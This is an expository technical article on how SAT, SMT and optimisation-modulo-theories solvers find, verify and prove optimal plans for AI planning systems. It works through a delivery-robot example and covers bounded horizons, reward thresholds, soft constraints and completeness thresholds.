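# What bounded model checking and SMT-based optimisation can guarantee about the plans of AI systems

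## Planning as a search over executions of limited length

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to take a system from its present state to a goal. Some planners do this with logic. They describe the world as a formula, add the requirement that the goal holds at the end, and pass the result to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds such values, they encode the plan. If it proves that there are none, no plan of the length being considered exists.

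Both of the solver's answers are mathematical statements about the formula, which is why the method attracts people who want assurances about what an AI system will do. But the formula is only a description of the world. How useful the answers are in practice depends on what that description includes and how many steps ahead the solver searched.

### States, actions and the planning formula

*Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) gives the standard definitions for classical planning, the simplest setting, where there is one initial state and every action has exactly one outcome. A state assigns true or false to each of a fixed set of variables. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which make certain variables true or false. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions in which each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the last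 state satisfies the goal.

To turn this into a single formula, the planner makes a separate copy of the variables for each point in time. The horizon, k, is the largest number of steps the solver considers, so there are k + 1 copies, s0 to sk. The formula is

I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1,sk) ∧ G(sk)

where ∧ means "and". I(s0) fixes the initial state. T is the transition model, the planner's formal description of states, actions and what each action changes, and T(s,s′) is true exactly when some action leads from s to s′. G(sk) is the goal, applied to the final state. An assignment of values that makes the whole formula true is a witness, and it contains the complete history of one execution: every state, and with it the action taken at every step.

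Most of the work is in writing T. Besides the precondition, T needs a rule for the next value of every variable. In Rintanen's version, a variable is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. The rule must cover variables that the action does not affect, even though it seems obvious that they stay the same. Otherwise a locked door could be open at the next step because nothing in the formula kept it shut, and a solver looking for any route to the goal may well return a plan that goes through the door.

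Rintanen's theorem is that the formula is satisfiable (some assignment makes it true) if and only if a sequence of k actions leads from the initial state to the goal. *Symbolic Numeric Planning with Patterns* (Cardellini, Giunchiglia and Maratea, 2023) distinguishes two conditions that T must meet for such a result to hold. T is correct if every solution of T corresponds to actions that can be executed in the planning problem and have the result T gives. If T is incorrect, the search can return an invalid plan. T is complete if every executable action has a corresponding solution of T. If T is incomplete, the search can report that no plan exists when one does.

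As written, the formula covers only executions of exactly k steps. The encoding can also cover shorter plans by allowing steps in which nothing happens. Aalto University's *Planning as Satisfiability* page lists both variants, with exactly one action per time point or at most one.

Fixing a horizon makes the problem manageable. Classical planning without a bound is PSPACE-complete, which is presumed to be harder than satisfiability. With a polynomial bound on the number of actions, it is NP-complete, like satisfiability. The usual procedure tests horizons k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first satisfiable formula, so it finds a shortest plan. In many of Rintanen's measurements, the last unsatisfiable formulas before that point took far longer to solve than the first satisfiable one. Some planners therefore test several horizons in parallel and stop when one yields a plan. These plans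 are just as valid, but a shorter plan may exist if the tests for shorter horizons did not finish.

### A plan or a bug

Engineers solve the same formula to look for faults in chip designs and protocols. Model checking automatically compares a system's possible behaviours with a specification. In bounded model checking, the engineer uses a solver to check whether any execution of at most k steps has a given property, usually an undesirable one. I and T describe the design, and a description of the bad states replaces the goal.

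*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) works through a small example in which two processes share a resource and two bits record which of them is using it. The system starts at 00 and must never reach 11, where both use the resource at once. In a sound design, the system returns to 00 before the other process enters. The paper then adds a faulty transition from 10 to 11 and sets k = 2. The formula requires a legal path of three states that includes 11, and the assignment 00, 10, 11 satisfies it. This assignment gives an engineer the steps needed to reproduce the fault, and it would be a plan of two actions if the goal were to reach 11.

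Biere and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with AI planning, but they note that classical planning is only about whether a state can be reached, while model checkers also handle properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A finite path can refute such a property only if it loops back on itself and so represents an infinite path. The two problems are the same when the question is whether something bad can happen within k steps. If the solver finds no witness, the engineer can conclude only that the design is free of the fault up to step k, since it could still fail at step k + 1.

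### From SAT to numbers and time

In 1992, before bounded model checking was developed, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating planning problems into propositional formulas, whose variables are either true or false. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes such a formula true, could then search for a plan. Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that the idea began as a way to generate interesting test problems for solvers and seemed impractical for planning. Better encodings made it competitive in 1996. Heuristic search then outperformed it so clearly that many researchers dismissed the earlier success as a fluke, until the planner Satplan won the track for optimal plans at the 2004 international planning competition.

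Kautz attributes the comeback to harder competition problems and faster solvers, and his timings support the second explanation. One airport-scheduling formula had about 250,000 variables and 13.8 million clauses. Two leading solvers from 1997 could not solve it within 24 hours, while a 2001 solver took 847 seconds and a 2004 solver took 13 seconds.

Bounded model checking followed in 1999, when *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, proposed replacing binary decision diagrams with SAT solvers. Model checkers of the time used these diagrams, a type of graph, to represent sets of states, and the diagrams often outgrew the available memory. On the largest version of a circuit with a deliberate error, the better of two diagram-based checkers took 1,429 seconds to find a counterexample, while the SAT solvers took a second or less. Biere and colleagues chose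 examples on which the diagrams were known to perform badly, so the gap is not typical, and their 2003 survey adds that some problems suit the older method better. Chip companies nevertheless adopted bounded model checking alongside the older method within about three years of its introduction.

True-or-false variables are poorly suited to representing battery levels, budgets and time. Steven Wolfman and Daniel Weld extended the planning formula to numerical variables in 1999, and in 2005 Ji-Ae Shin and Ernest Davis gave a systematic encoding for actions that take time and overlap. In encodings of this type, each step has a numerical time stamp, and an action of duration d requires a later step exactly d time units after it starts, when its effects occur. These formulas need an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula that includes arithmetic or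 other theories can be made true. Model checking has also adopted SMT solvers, and Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* lists bounded model checking among the applications of these solvers.

### How an SMT solver reaches its answer

Most current SMT solvers combine a SAT solver, which handles the logical structure, with a theory solver, which handles only lists of arithmetic facts. Lecture notes from the University of Iowa call this the lazy approach and name cvc5, MathSAT, Yices and Z3 among the systems that use it. (The eager alternative translates the arithmetic into propositional logic at the outset.) The following three-line formula builds on an example from lecture slides on Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft:

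- x ≥ 0
- y = x + 1
- y > 2 or y < 1

The solver begins with a Boolean abstraction, which replaces each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false variable and turns the formula into p1 and p2 and (p3 or p4). At this stage the SAT solver processes only these variables, not the arithmetic they stand for, so it may well set p1, p2 and p4 to true and p3 to false.

The theory solver then checks the proposal, which translates back to x ≥ 0, y = x + 1, y ≤ 2 and y < 1. The first two constraints force y to be at least 1, which contradicts y < 1. The theory solver reports the conflict, and the SAT solver adds the clause "not p1, or not p2, or not p4" to its formula. Course notes from the University of Washington describe the simplest version of this loop, where the learned clause excludes only the assignment that failed. The clause here is stronger. It leaves out p3 because y ≤ 2 played no part in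 the contradiction, so it also blocks the assignment with p3 and p4 both true, which would also fail.

On the second round the SAT solver must make p4 false and p3 true. The theory solver then receives x ≥ 0, y = x + 1, y > 2 and y ≥ 1, and finds the witness x = 2, y = 3. If the third line had been only y < 1, the learned clause would have left the SAT solver no assignment to propose, and the answer would have been "unsatisfiable". An "unsatisfiable" answer depends on every conflict clause learned along the way, so a mistake in the arithmetic reasoning could produce a false proof that no plan exists.

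### A delivery robot

A small example shows what such answers cover. A robot starts at its depot with a charge of 10, and its charge must never fall below 2. It can do three jobs, each a round trip that it may make at most once. It can also recharge at the depot, to a maximum of 10.

| Action | Effect on charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| far | −5 | +7 |
| near | −3 | +4 |
| small | −2 | +2 |
| recharge | +4, up to a cap of 10 | −1 |

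Five variables describe the state. The number c is the charge and r is the reward so far, while F, N and S record whether the robot has done the far, near and small jobs. Four more variables, named after the actions, record what the robot does in a given step. The initial state is c = 10, r = 0, with F, N and S all false. With a prime marking values after the step, T(s,s′) is the conjunction of these lines:

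```
far       →  ¬F  ∧  c − 5 ≥ 2  ∧  c′ = c − 5  ∧  r′ = r + 7
near      →  ¬N  ∧  c − 3 ≥ 2  ∧  c′ = c − 3  ∧  r′ = r + 4
small     →  ¬S  ∧  c − 2 ≥ 2  ∧  c′ = c − 2  ∧  r′ = r + 2
recharge  →  c′ = min(c + 4, 10)  ∧  r′ = r − 1
no action →  c′ = c  ∧  r′ = r
F′ ↔ (F ∨ far)     N′ ↔ (N ∨ near)     S′ ↔ (S ∨ small)
at most one of far, near, small, recharge is true
```

The arrow → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". The line with F′, N′ and S′ ensures that a job stays done once it is done and cannot become done by itself. Because the "no action" line permits idle steps, a formula with horizon k covers every plan of at most k actions.

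The condition c − 5 ≥ 2 and its two counterparts make the charge limit a hard constraint, which every accepted plan must meet whatever its reward. They test the charge only at the end of a trip. This is enough here because the charge only falls during the trip, which is an assumption about the world that the solver cannot check.

Suppose the goal is to finish the far and near jobs, with k = 3. One witness is far, near, then an idle step, with charges 10, 5, 2 and 2. Another is far, recharge, near, with charges 10, 5, 9 and 6. The second includes an unnecessary recharge, which lowers the reward by 1, but the solver can return either because the formula does not yet include a preference between plans. Finding the plan with the highest reward requires an optimiser, which searches for the best witness.

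To see how the solver finds bugs in the robot example, suppose a programmer forgets the three charge conditions, and a colleague uses the solver to check whether any execution reaches a charge below 2. The faulty model passes this check for k = 2, since even the two jobs that use the most charge leave exactly 2. It fails for k = 3, where the solver returns an execution that does all three jobs in some order and ends with a charge of 0.

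For a given transition model and horizon, a solver's answer can support four claims:

1. This plan is valid: every action in it is possible when its turn comes, and the last state satisfies the goal.
2. The plan is safe up to step k: every state from s0 to sk meets the hard constraints.
3. The plan is the best: no other plan of at most k steps that reaches the goal and meets the hard constraints has a higher reward.
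4. No plan exists: no sequence of at most k actions reaches the goal within the constraints, as when the robot has to finish all three jobs in three steps.

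## Adding a reward: how an SMT optimiser finds the best plan

A witness proves that a plan is valid, but does not show whether a better plan exists. Optimisation modulo theories (OMT) extends SMT solving to find the satisfying assignment with the best value of an objective, such as the reward r after the last step.

Adding a reward hardly changes the planning formula. *SMarTplan* (Bit-Monnot, Leofante and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for factory robots that attaches a cost to every step and minimises the total, while the goal remains a condition that every plan must meet. The result is the lowest-cost plan of at most p steps. Throughout this section, "best" means best within the horizon. In Z3, the user adds a single command to maximise or minimise a quantity, which can be an integer, a real number or a bit-vector (an integer with a fixed number of binary digits), according to Microsoft's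 *Arithmetical Optimization*.

### Beating the last plan

Current OMT solvers commonly use a loop known as linear search, which Masina and Sebastiani (2025), in *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories*, set out in detail. For a planner that maximises reward, it has four steps:

1. The SMT solver finds any plan that satisfies the formula.
2. A theory optimiser keeps the arithmetic conditions that hold in this plan and finds the highest reward they allow.
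3. The solver adds the condition that the reward must be strictly higher than this value, and searches again.
4. When the formula becomes unsatisfiable, the last plan found is the best.

Take the robot with k = 2, no goal, and the reward after two steps, r2, as the objective. One possible run looks like this:

| Round | Added condition | Plan found | Charge | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | near, small | 10, 7, 5 | 6 |
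| 2 | r2 > 6 | far, small | 10, 5, 3 | 9 |
| 3 | r2 > 9 | far, near | 10, 5, 2 | 11 |
| 4 | r2 > 11 | unsatisfiable | | |

Without the fourth round, we would only know that 11 is the best reward found so far. The unsatisfiable formula proves that no two-step plan earns more, including the plans the solver never produced. The model allows 22 two-step sequences, counting idle steps, and this run visited three of them. More than one plan can reach the optimal value. Near followed by far also earns 11, so the solver could have returned the jobs in either order.

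Step 2 changes nothing here, because the choice of actions already determines the charge and the reward. It matters when a plan contains continuous quantities. Suppose the robot can sell the depot any real amount x of electricity up to 4, at 1 per unit. A solver that only had to improve on its previous answer might return x = 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and continue forever without reaching 4. A theory optimiser for linear arithmetic, typically an extension of the simplex method, finds x = 4 directly.

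In *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*, Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli (2024) prove that if this kind of search ends because no better solution remains, the last solution is optimal. They also prove that the search must end if the objective's possible values contain no infinite sequence of improvements. The original robot meets this condition because it has only finitely many plans of a given length. For continuous quantities, they show that putting an exact optimiser inside the loop also guarantees that the search ends, provided that an optimum exists and no branch of the search is unbounded.

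Binary search is the main alternative. The solver keeps a range that must contain the best value and tests a point inside it. The robot's three jobs are worth 13 in total, so the range 0 to 15 is wide enough. The solver first looks for a plan worth at least 8 and finds "far, small", worth 9. It then looks for one worth at least 12 and finds none, so the best reward lies between 9 and 11. Finally, it looks for one worth at least 10 and finds "far, near", worth 11, which ends the search. If rewards can be real numbers, the range could keep halving forever, so solvers have to mix in steps of linear search.

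### Interrupted searches and objectives without a best value

The user can stop either search early and take the best plan found so far. That plan satisfies the whole formula, so it is valid and meets every hard constraint, but the solver has not proved that no better plan exists.

The method determines how much the user knows about the shortfall. If linear search stops after the second round, the user has a plan worth 9 but no upper limit on what another plan could earn. Binary search stopped after its second test gives the user the same plan and also shows that no plan earns more than 11. Z3's programming interface includes a function that returns such an upper bound. Linear search may also stop after it has found the best plan but before it has proved that no other plan is better, which is what happens if it runs out of time in the fourth round.

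Some objectives have no best value. If the depot accepts any amount of electricity *less than* 4, there is always a slightly larger sale that earns more, and no plan earns the full 4. Z3 writes this limit as 4 − ε, where ε is an infinitely small positive quantity, but the robot can't sell that amount. The planner has to return a plan that falls short of 4 by some small, definite margin, or its designer has to change the constraint to "at most 4".

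If the designer sets no limit on x and forgets to subtract the sale from the charge, the objective is unbounded, meaning that for any given reward, some plan earns more. Real robots don't earn unlimited rewards in two steps, so an unbounded objective nearly always means that the model is missing a constraint.

Solvers can get these cases wrong. Z3's *opt* component had a bug that made it report 0, instead of 1 − ε, as the maximum of r when the only constraint was r < 1. The fix was in the code by July 2026. Another fix to Z3 addresses a bug that produced a finite minimum, under some settings, for an objective with no lower limit.

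Users also need a consistent way to tell the possible outcomes apart. *A Proposal for an OMT Extension to SMT-LIB* (Tsiskaridze, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) suggests standard answers for all OMT solvers: optimal, limit-optimal, non-optimal, unbounded, unsat and unknown. A planning system should keep this label with the plan, because the list of actions alone doesn't show whether the plan is optimal or just the best one found before the search was interrupted.

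### A goal in the constraints or in the reward

So far, goals have been hard constraints. Many AI agents instead only receive a reward for reaching the goal, which gives a much weaker assurance that they will reach it.

Suppose the robot's small job is to deliver medicine that has to arrive. With k = 2 and no hard constraint, the optimiser chooses *far, near*, worth 11, and the medicine stays at the depot. If the delivery is a hard constraint, the best plan is *far, small*, worth 9. Every accepted plan will then include the delivery, however large the rewards for the other jobs, and if the delivery is impossible, the solver will report that no plan exists.

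The designer could try to fix this by raising the reward for delivering the medicine from 2 to some larger number w. The best plan with the delivery then earns 7 + w, and the best plan without it earns 11. If w is below 4, the robot never delivers the medicine. If w is exactly 4, the two tie and the solver can return a plan of either kind. The plan is certain to include the delivery only if w is above 4.

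*Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) proves a general version of this threshold. The paper's agent predicts the results of possible action sequences and selects the sequence with the highest total reward. It is certain to reach a goal within J steps only if the goal is reachable in that time and some trajectory through the goal earns strictly more than every trajectory that misses it. If the reward at the goal is too low to meet the second condition, the probability of reaching the goal is below 1.

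They also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary:

γ^J · r(goal) > total discounted reward of any trajectory that misses the goal

Here r(goal) is the reward at the goal, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), the test passes only if the medicine delivery is worth more than 11. For any w above 4 and up to 11, the test fails even though the best plan includes the delivery. However, the designer needs to know only how much the agent could earn elsewhere, not what it would collect on the way to the goal. An and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of giving the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which fails when other states have rewards of a similar size.

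The proofs assume that the world is deterministic, that the agent's model predicts rewards correctly, and that the agent searches every possible trajectory. An OMT solver that runs to completion can perform this exhaustive search, but whether the other two assumptions hold depends on the world.

An agent can also keep choosing plans that reach the goal without ever reaching it. The agent in the paper carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again. Suppose the goal is always one step away, reaching it earns 100 and ends the task, and waiting earns 1 per step. An agent that looks three steps ahead without discounting can earn at most 3 without reaching the goal, so the test is easily satisfied. But its best plan is to wait twice and then go to the goal, for a total of 102. After the first wait, it plans three steps ahead again and finds the same best plan, so it keeps waiting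 and never arrives. It would arrive if it carried out the whole plan, or if it looked one step less far ahead each time it planned.

When goals are ranked by preference, An and colleagues require each goal's reward to exceed whatever the agent could collect from less preferred goals. Without discounting, this makes each goal worth more than J times the next one down. With ten steps and four goals, the top goal needs more than 1,000 times the reward of the lowest. These rewards are hard to maintain as a system changes, and OMT solvers can express priorities more directly.

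### Weights and priorities

A soft constraint is a condition that a plan should meet if possible. Each one has a weight, and the solver looks for an assignment that meets every hard constraint and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it meets. This problem is called weighted MaxSMT. *νZ* (Bjørner and Phan, 2014) describes how Z3 came to support such optimisation alongside ordinary objectives. In Z3, a soft constraint has a weight of 1 unless the user sets another value.

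The designer can also subtract the weight of each broken constraint from the reward. The optimiser then breaks a constraint if doing so gains more reward than the weight takes away. Suppose the far job takes the robot through a corridor full of schoolchildren, and the designer adds a soft constraint with weight 3 against going there. With k = 2, the plan (far, near) now scores 11 − 3 = 8. The best plan that avoids the corridor is (near, small), which scores 6, so the robot goes through the corridor.

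A weight of 6 reverses the result, since the plan "far, near" then scores only 5. But the protection depends on every other number in the model. If a customer offers 9 instead of 7 for the far job, the plan through the corridor scores 13 − 6 = 7 and wins again, although the corridor rule is unchanged. A longer horizon can have the same effect by giving the robot time for more paid work on a route that breaks the rule once. A weighted penalty therefore suits an inconvenience that enough reward can outweigh, such as a late parcel, but not a condition that must hold whatever the reward.

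A lexicographic ordering ranks two plans by the first objective on which they differ, regardless of the objectives further down the list. With "avoid the corridor" first and reward second, the solver compares rewards only among plans that avoid the corridor, so it returns near, small, however large the reward for the far job. Microsoft's *Combining Objectives* explains that Z3 uses this ordering by default, giving priority to the objective declared first. Groups of soft constraints work the same way.

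However, the first objective in a lexicographic ordering is not a hard constraint. If a hard constraint requires the far job and the corridor is the only way there, the solver returns a plan that goes through the corridor, even when avoiding it is the first objective. If avoiding the corridor were also a hard constraint, the solver would report that no plan exists, and a person could decide what to do next. The ordering also permits no trade-offs between objectives. If the first objective were to minimise the seconds spent in the corridor, the solver would give up any number of deliveries to save one second.

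Other ways of combining objectives leave more of the choice to the user. OptiMathSAT, an OMT solver described by Sebastiani and Trentin in *OPTIMATHSAT*, can also optimise each objective separately or improve the worst of several objectives. Z3 can look for Pareto-optimal solutions, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The user then decides how much reward a safer route is worth.

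### Three robots and twelve zones

An optimal plan is of little use to a robot if proving it optimal takes too long. Leofante, Ábrahám and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in *On the Synthesis of Guaranteed-Quality Plans for Robot Fleets in Logistics Scenarios*, using a task from the RoboCup Logistics League, a robot competition in a simplified factory. Before production starts, a team's three robots must explore 12 zones to find the team's machines. Exactly one robot must visit each zone, and planning and exploration together must take no more than 20 minutes. The objective is to minimise the distance covered by whichever robot travels furthest.

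The first encoding, A, has one variable for the zone each robot visits at each step and another for the distance the robot has covered so far. For one layout of 12 zones, Z3 took 286.7 seconds, almost a quarter of the time allowed, to prove that the optimum was 12.6. Leofante and colleagues then tried five more encodings of the same problem. In the table, conflicts are the dead ends the solver reached during the search.

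| Encoding | Change | Seconds | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First version | 286.7 | 486,988 |
| B | A, plus: no partial distance exceeds the robot's total distance | 255.6 | 449,485 |
| C | B, plus: one particular zone goes to one particular robot | 81.6 | 198,249 |
| D | C, plus: an explicit list of the possible values of each position | 54.2 | 161,134 |
| E | C, with true-or-false variables replacing statements about positions | over 300 | – |
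| F | New variables for assigning zones to robots, limits on integers, and a linear objective | 36.2 | 101,308 |

The line added in B follows from the rest of the formula, so it excludes no plans. It is there to help the solver detect dead ends sooner. In A, the solver could discover that a route was too long only after choosing every zone on it, and it then attributed the conflict to the entire route. With the extra line, the solver can rule out a route from its first few zones.

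The change in C relies on symmetry. All three robots start from the same place, so swapping their routes produces a different assignment with the same longest distance, and the solver wastes time examining both. Assigning one zone to one robot in advance removes some of these duplicates. This is safe only because the robots are interchangeable. If one were slower than the others and the objective were time, the same constraint could exclude the best plan, and the solver would still report an optimum, but only among the remaining plans.

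E was meant to reduce the arithmetic, but Z3 could not finish within five minutes for either 10 or 12 zones. The gain from F came partly from its objective. Earlier versions identified the robot that travelled furthest by multiplying distances by true-or-false variables. F instead requires the first robot to travel at least as far as the second, and the second at least as far as the third, so the solver only has to minimise the first robot's distance.

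On 100 layouts of 12 zones that occur often in the competition, Z3 with encoding F found and proved the optimum for 66 within two minutes each. F requires each leg of a route to be *at least* as long as the distance between its zones, and relies on minimisation to make the two equal. When Leofante and colleagues replaced "at least" with "equal to", the number solved fell to 46.

Guaranteeing the best plan can take far longer than finding a plan without that guarantee. POPF, a heuristic planner that does not guarantee quality, found a plan for the original layout in 0.04 seconds, about 900 times faster than encoding F, but its longest route was 20.54, or 63 per cent above the optimum of 12.6. Leofante and colleagues then gave POPF's result to Z3 as an upper limit, so that Z3 could ignore anything worse. This raised the number of solved layouts from 66 to 70. Among the 66 that Z3 had already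 solved, they found no statistically significant gain in speed, and 27 per cent took longer than before. The optimum is also a distance in the model, which leaves out delays such as robots getting in each other's way.

### Solver performance in 2025 and 2026

Newer solvers are faster, but by how much depends heavily on the problem. Masina and Sebastiani's improvement concerns step 2 of linear search. The following formula, adapted from their example, shows the idea, with x as the quantity to maximise:

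- 2x − 3y ≤ 6 or x ≤ 4
- y ≤ 2 or y ≤ 9 − 3x or x < −2

Solvers usually assign true or false to all five statements before they call the theory optimiser. If every statement except x < −2 is true, the highest possible x is 3. But the formula needs only one true statement in each line. If the solver drops y ≤ 9 − 3x, x can rise to 4. If it also drops x ≤ 4, it reaches the optimum for the whole formula, x = 6, in one round of the loop instead of several.

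Masina and Sebastiani built two versions of this into OptiMathSAT. The basic version drops any statement the formula does not need, while the guided version first drops those that block a better value. They tested both on 1,520 formulas from industrial planning problems with action durations, using horizons from 5 to 40 and a limit of 1,200 seconds. The original solver ran out of time on 246 formulas, the basic version on 211 and the guided version on 212. Many of the others took up to half as long as before. When time ran out, the new versions had generally found much better plans than the original, which is useful for a robot that has to act on whatever plan it has.

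Results were less encouraging on a packing problem, which was to fit between 25 and 100 rectangles into a strip of fixed height using as little length as possible. No version of the solver finished any of the 100 instances within 1,200 seconds. The guided version found far shorter arrangements than the others, but it did not prove that any of them were optimal.

In *Synthesizing Best Abstract Transformers via Parallel Bit-Vector Optimization*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) present Spear, a solver that uses several processor cores at once. With eight cores, Spear solved 45 to 52 per cent more instances than Z3's optimiser and OptiMathSAT, and was on average 7.4 times faster than Z3's optimiser and 5.4 times faster than OptiMathSAT. The instances came from the analysis of computer programs, where one formula has many separate objectives, such as the largest and smallest possible value of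 each variable. Spear can work on these objectives in parallel.

A planner with one total reward would benefit much less. Spear maximises a number by settling its binary digits in order, starting with the most significant, and each digit depends on the ones before it. For the robot, it tests for a reward of at least 8, then at least 12, then at least 10, as in the binary search above, and it can choose 10 as the next value only after ruling out 12.

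## From the best plan within the horizon to the best plan of any length

An optimiser's answer covers only plans of at most k actions. The delivery robot shows how much this can matter. With no goal and the total reward as the objective, the best plans at the first four horizons are:

| k | Best plan | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far | 10, 5 | 7 |
| 2 | far, near | 10, 5, 2 | 11 |
| 3 | far, near, idle | 10, 5, 2, 2 | 11 |
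| 4 | far, recharge, near, small | 10, 5, 9, 6, 4 | 12 |

Each row shows a bounded optimum, the best plan within its horizon. Someone who stopped at k = 3 because the reward was no longer rising would have missed the best plan. Recharging takes a step and lowers the reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the robot then has time for both remaining jobs.

Stopping once the best reward has stayed the same for a few more horizons would not be reliable either. Suppose each recharge took one step, added 0.04 units and reduced the reward by 0.01. The robot would need 50 recharges to gain the two extra units required for all three jobs. The best reward would stay at 11 from k = 2 to k = 52, then rise to 12.5 at k = 53.

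For the original robot, a short argument proves that 12 is the global optimum, the best reward for a plan of any length. The three jobs are worth 13 and use 10 units of charge. Without recharging, the robot can use only 8 units before it reaches the limit of 2, so it must skip at least one job. The least valuable job is worth 2, so such a plan earns at most 11. A plan with at least one recharge earns at most 13 − 1 = 12, and the four-step plan earns 12.

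### How long the best plan can be

The argument above depends on a person noticing the right facts about the robot. A more general approach is to find a completeness threshold. In *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, Abdulaziz (2021) defines this as a number of steps such that, for any plan, there is a plan of at most that many steps that costs no more. If the horizon is at least this large, the best plan within the horizon is also the best plan of any length.

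Every planning problem with finitely many states and no negative costs has such a threshold. If a plan visits the same state twice, cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that still reaches the goal and costs no more. Some cheapest plan therefore never repeats a state, and its length is at most the number of states minus one. With n true-or-false variables, that limit is 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a billion for 30 variables.

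If we ignore the reward counter, the robot has at most nine charge levels (2 to 10) and eight combinations of finished jobs, which gives at most 72 states and a completeness threshold of 71. But the longest route from its starting state that never repeats a state has only seven actions: far, recharge, recharge, near, recharge, small, recharge. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest such route from any possible starting state, and it is also a completeness threshold.

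The recurrence diameter is hard to compute, and Abdulaziz notes that existing methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. It can also be far larger than necessary. If a system has ten true-or-false variables and a single action can take it from any state to any other, no plan needs more than one step. But a path can visit all 1,024 states without repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is 1,023.

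The ordinary diameter is smaller. If you find the shortest route from each state to every state it can reach, the diameter is the number of steps in the longest of these routes. Searching that far settles whether a goal or a bad state is reachable, but not which plan is cheapest. Suppose actions from A to B and from B to C cost 1 each, and a direct action from A to C costs 3. The diameter is 1, but the cheapest route from A to C has two steps. The diameter is also hard to find. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for circuits essentially have to compute every reachable state, which scales badly.

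Costs can give a better bound. If every action costs at least c_min > 0 and the planner already has a plan of cost C, no cheaper plan can have more than C/c_min actions. Similarly, once the solver has found a plan worth 11 for the robot, any better plan can contain at most one recharge, because two would limit its reward to 11. A better plan can therefore have at most four actions, so solving for k = 4 is enough. In most problems the bound is larger. If the known plan costs 500 and the cheapest action costs 1, the bound is 500 steps, which makes the formula very large.

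When some actions have zero cost, this bound fails altogether. Abdulaziz instead uses a threshold based on how far a planner can shorten any action sequence by deleting actions without changing the final state. The threshold is valid because deleting actions never raises the cost, and practical methods exist for finding upper limits on it. In his experiments, a SAT solver searched for plans of progressively lower cost at the resulting horizons. Across all solver settings, it improved the starting plan for 236 of 406 logistics problems but proved optimality for only 41. A heuristic search planner solved 83 of the 406 optimally.

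### Representing everything that could still happen

*Optimal Planning Modulo Theories* (Leofante, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a length bound by changing the formula. Its planner, OMTPlan, handles problems with numerical variables. The formula starts with n ordinary steps, called concrete steps, and ends with an abstract suffix, which roughly describes everything that could happen after step n, however many steps follow.

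The suffix does not calculate new values. It records only which variables may still change, using three rules:

- An action can happen in the suffix if each of its preconditions either holds after step n or contains a variable that may still change.
- A variable may still change if an action in the suffix assigns it a value.
- The goal counts as reachable if each of its conditions either holds after step n or contains a variable that may still change.

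Further constraints stop actions in the suffix from enabling themselves in a circle.

The suffix is an over-approximation because it allows every possible continuation and many impossible ones. Suppose the robot has done the far job and has a charge of 5. The near job is possible and changes the charge, so the suffix then allows the small job too. But the near job would leave a charge of 2, too low for another trip.

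The suffix allows every real continuation, so an unsatisfiable formula proves that the problem has no plan of any length. If a plan existed, its first n actions would satisfy the concrete part and the suffix would allow the rest, so the formula would be satisfiable.

For example, suppose the robot has no charger and must finish all three jobs. OMTPlan requires the solver to put an action in every concrete step before it can use the suffix. With n = 0 or n = 1, the suffix still allows the missing jobs, so the formula is satisfiable. With n = 2, the robot has done two jobs. If the small job remains, the robot has 2 units and needs 4. If the near job remains, it has 3 and needs 5, and if the far job remains, it has 5 and needs 7. No other action can change the charge, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that no plan of any length exists, which is a much stronger result than showing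 that none exists within two steps.

The method can also fail to detect that a goal is impossible. If the robot gets its charger back and is given an additional job that uses 9 units, it would need a charge of 11 to start that job, but the maximum is 10. The suffix does not enforce this maximum. Because recharging changes the charge, the suffix treats the condition on the charge as achievable. The robot can fill any number of concrete steps with recharges, so the formula is satisfiable at every horizon. OMTPlan would continue up to a limit set by the user and report that it had found no plan within that limit, without establishing whether a longer one exists.

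An invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no action can break, settles this case. Here it is "the charge is at most 10 and the new job is undone". The solver has to check that the initial state meets the condition, that no single step leads from a state that meets it to one that doesn't, and that no goal state meets it. Each check involves at most one step, but together they cover executions of any length by induction. Finding a suitable invariant is difficult because a condition can be true of every reachable state and still be too weak to pass the single-step check.

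### When the solver can stop

OMTPlan minimises cost and requires every action to cost at least 1, so the robot's rewards have to be converted into costs. Each job and each recharge costs 1. Skipping a job becomes an action that costs the job's reward plus 1, and the goal is to have done or skipped every job. A plan's total cost is then 16 minus its original reward, so the best plan, with a reward of 12, costs 4.

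In the suffix, each action has the lowest cost it could have in any state. With one action per step, the search goes as follows:

| Concrete steps | Actions in concrete steps | Actions in suffix | Cost | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | far, near, small | 3 | 13 |
| 1 | far | near, small | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | far, near | recharge, small | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | far, recharge, near | small | 4 | 12 |
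| 4 | far, recharge, near, small | none | 4 | 12 |

The search stops at n = 4 because the cheapest solution no longer uses the suffix. Leofante and colleagues prove that such a solution is a global optimum. Suppose a cheaper plan existed with more than n steps. The first n steps of that plan could be kept and the rest moved to the suffix, where they would cost no more than before. This would give a cheaper solution to the same formula, but the solver has already proved that none exists.

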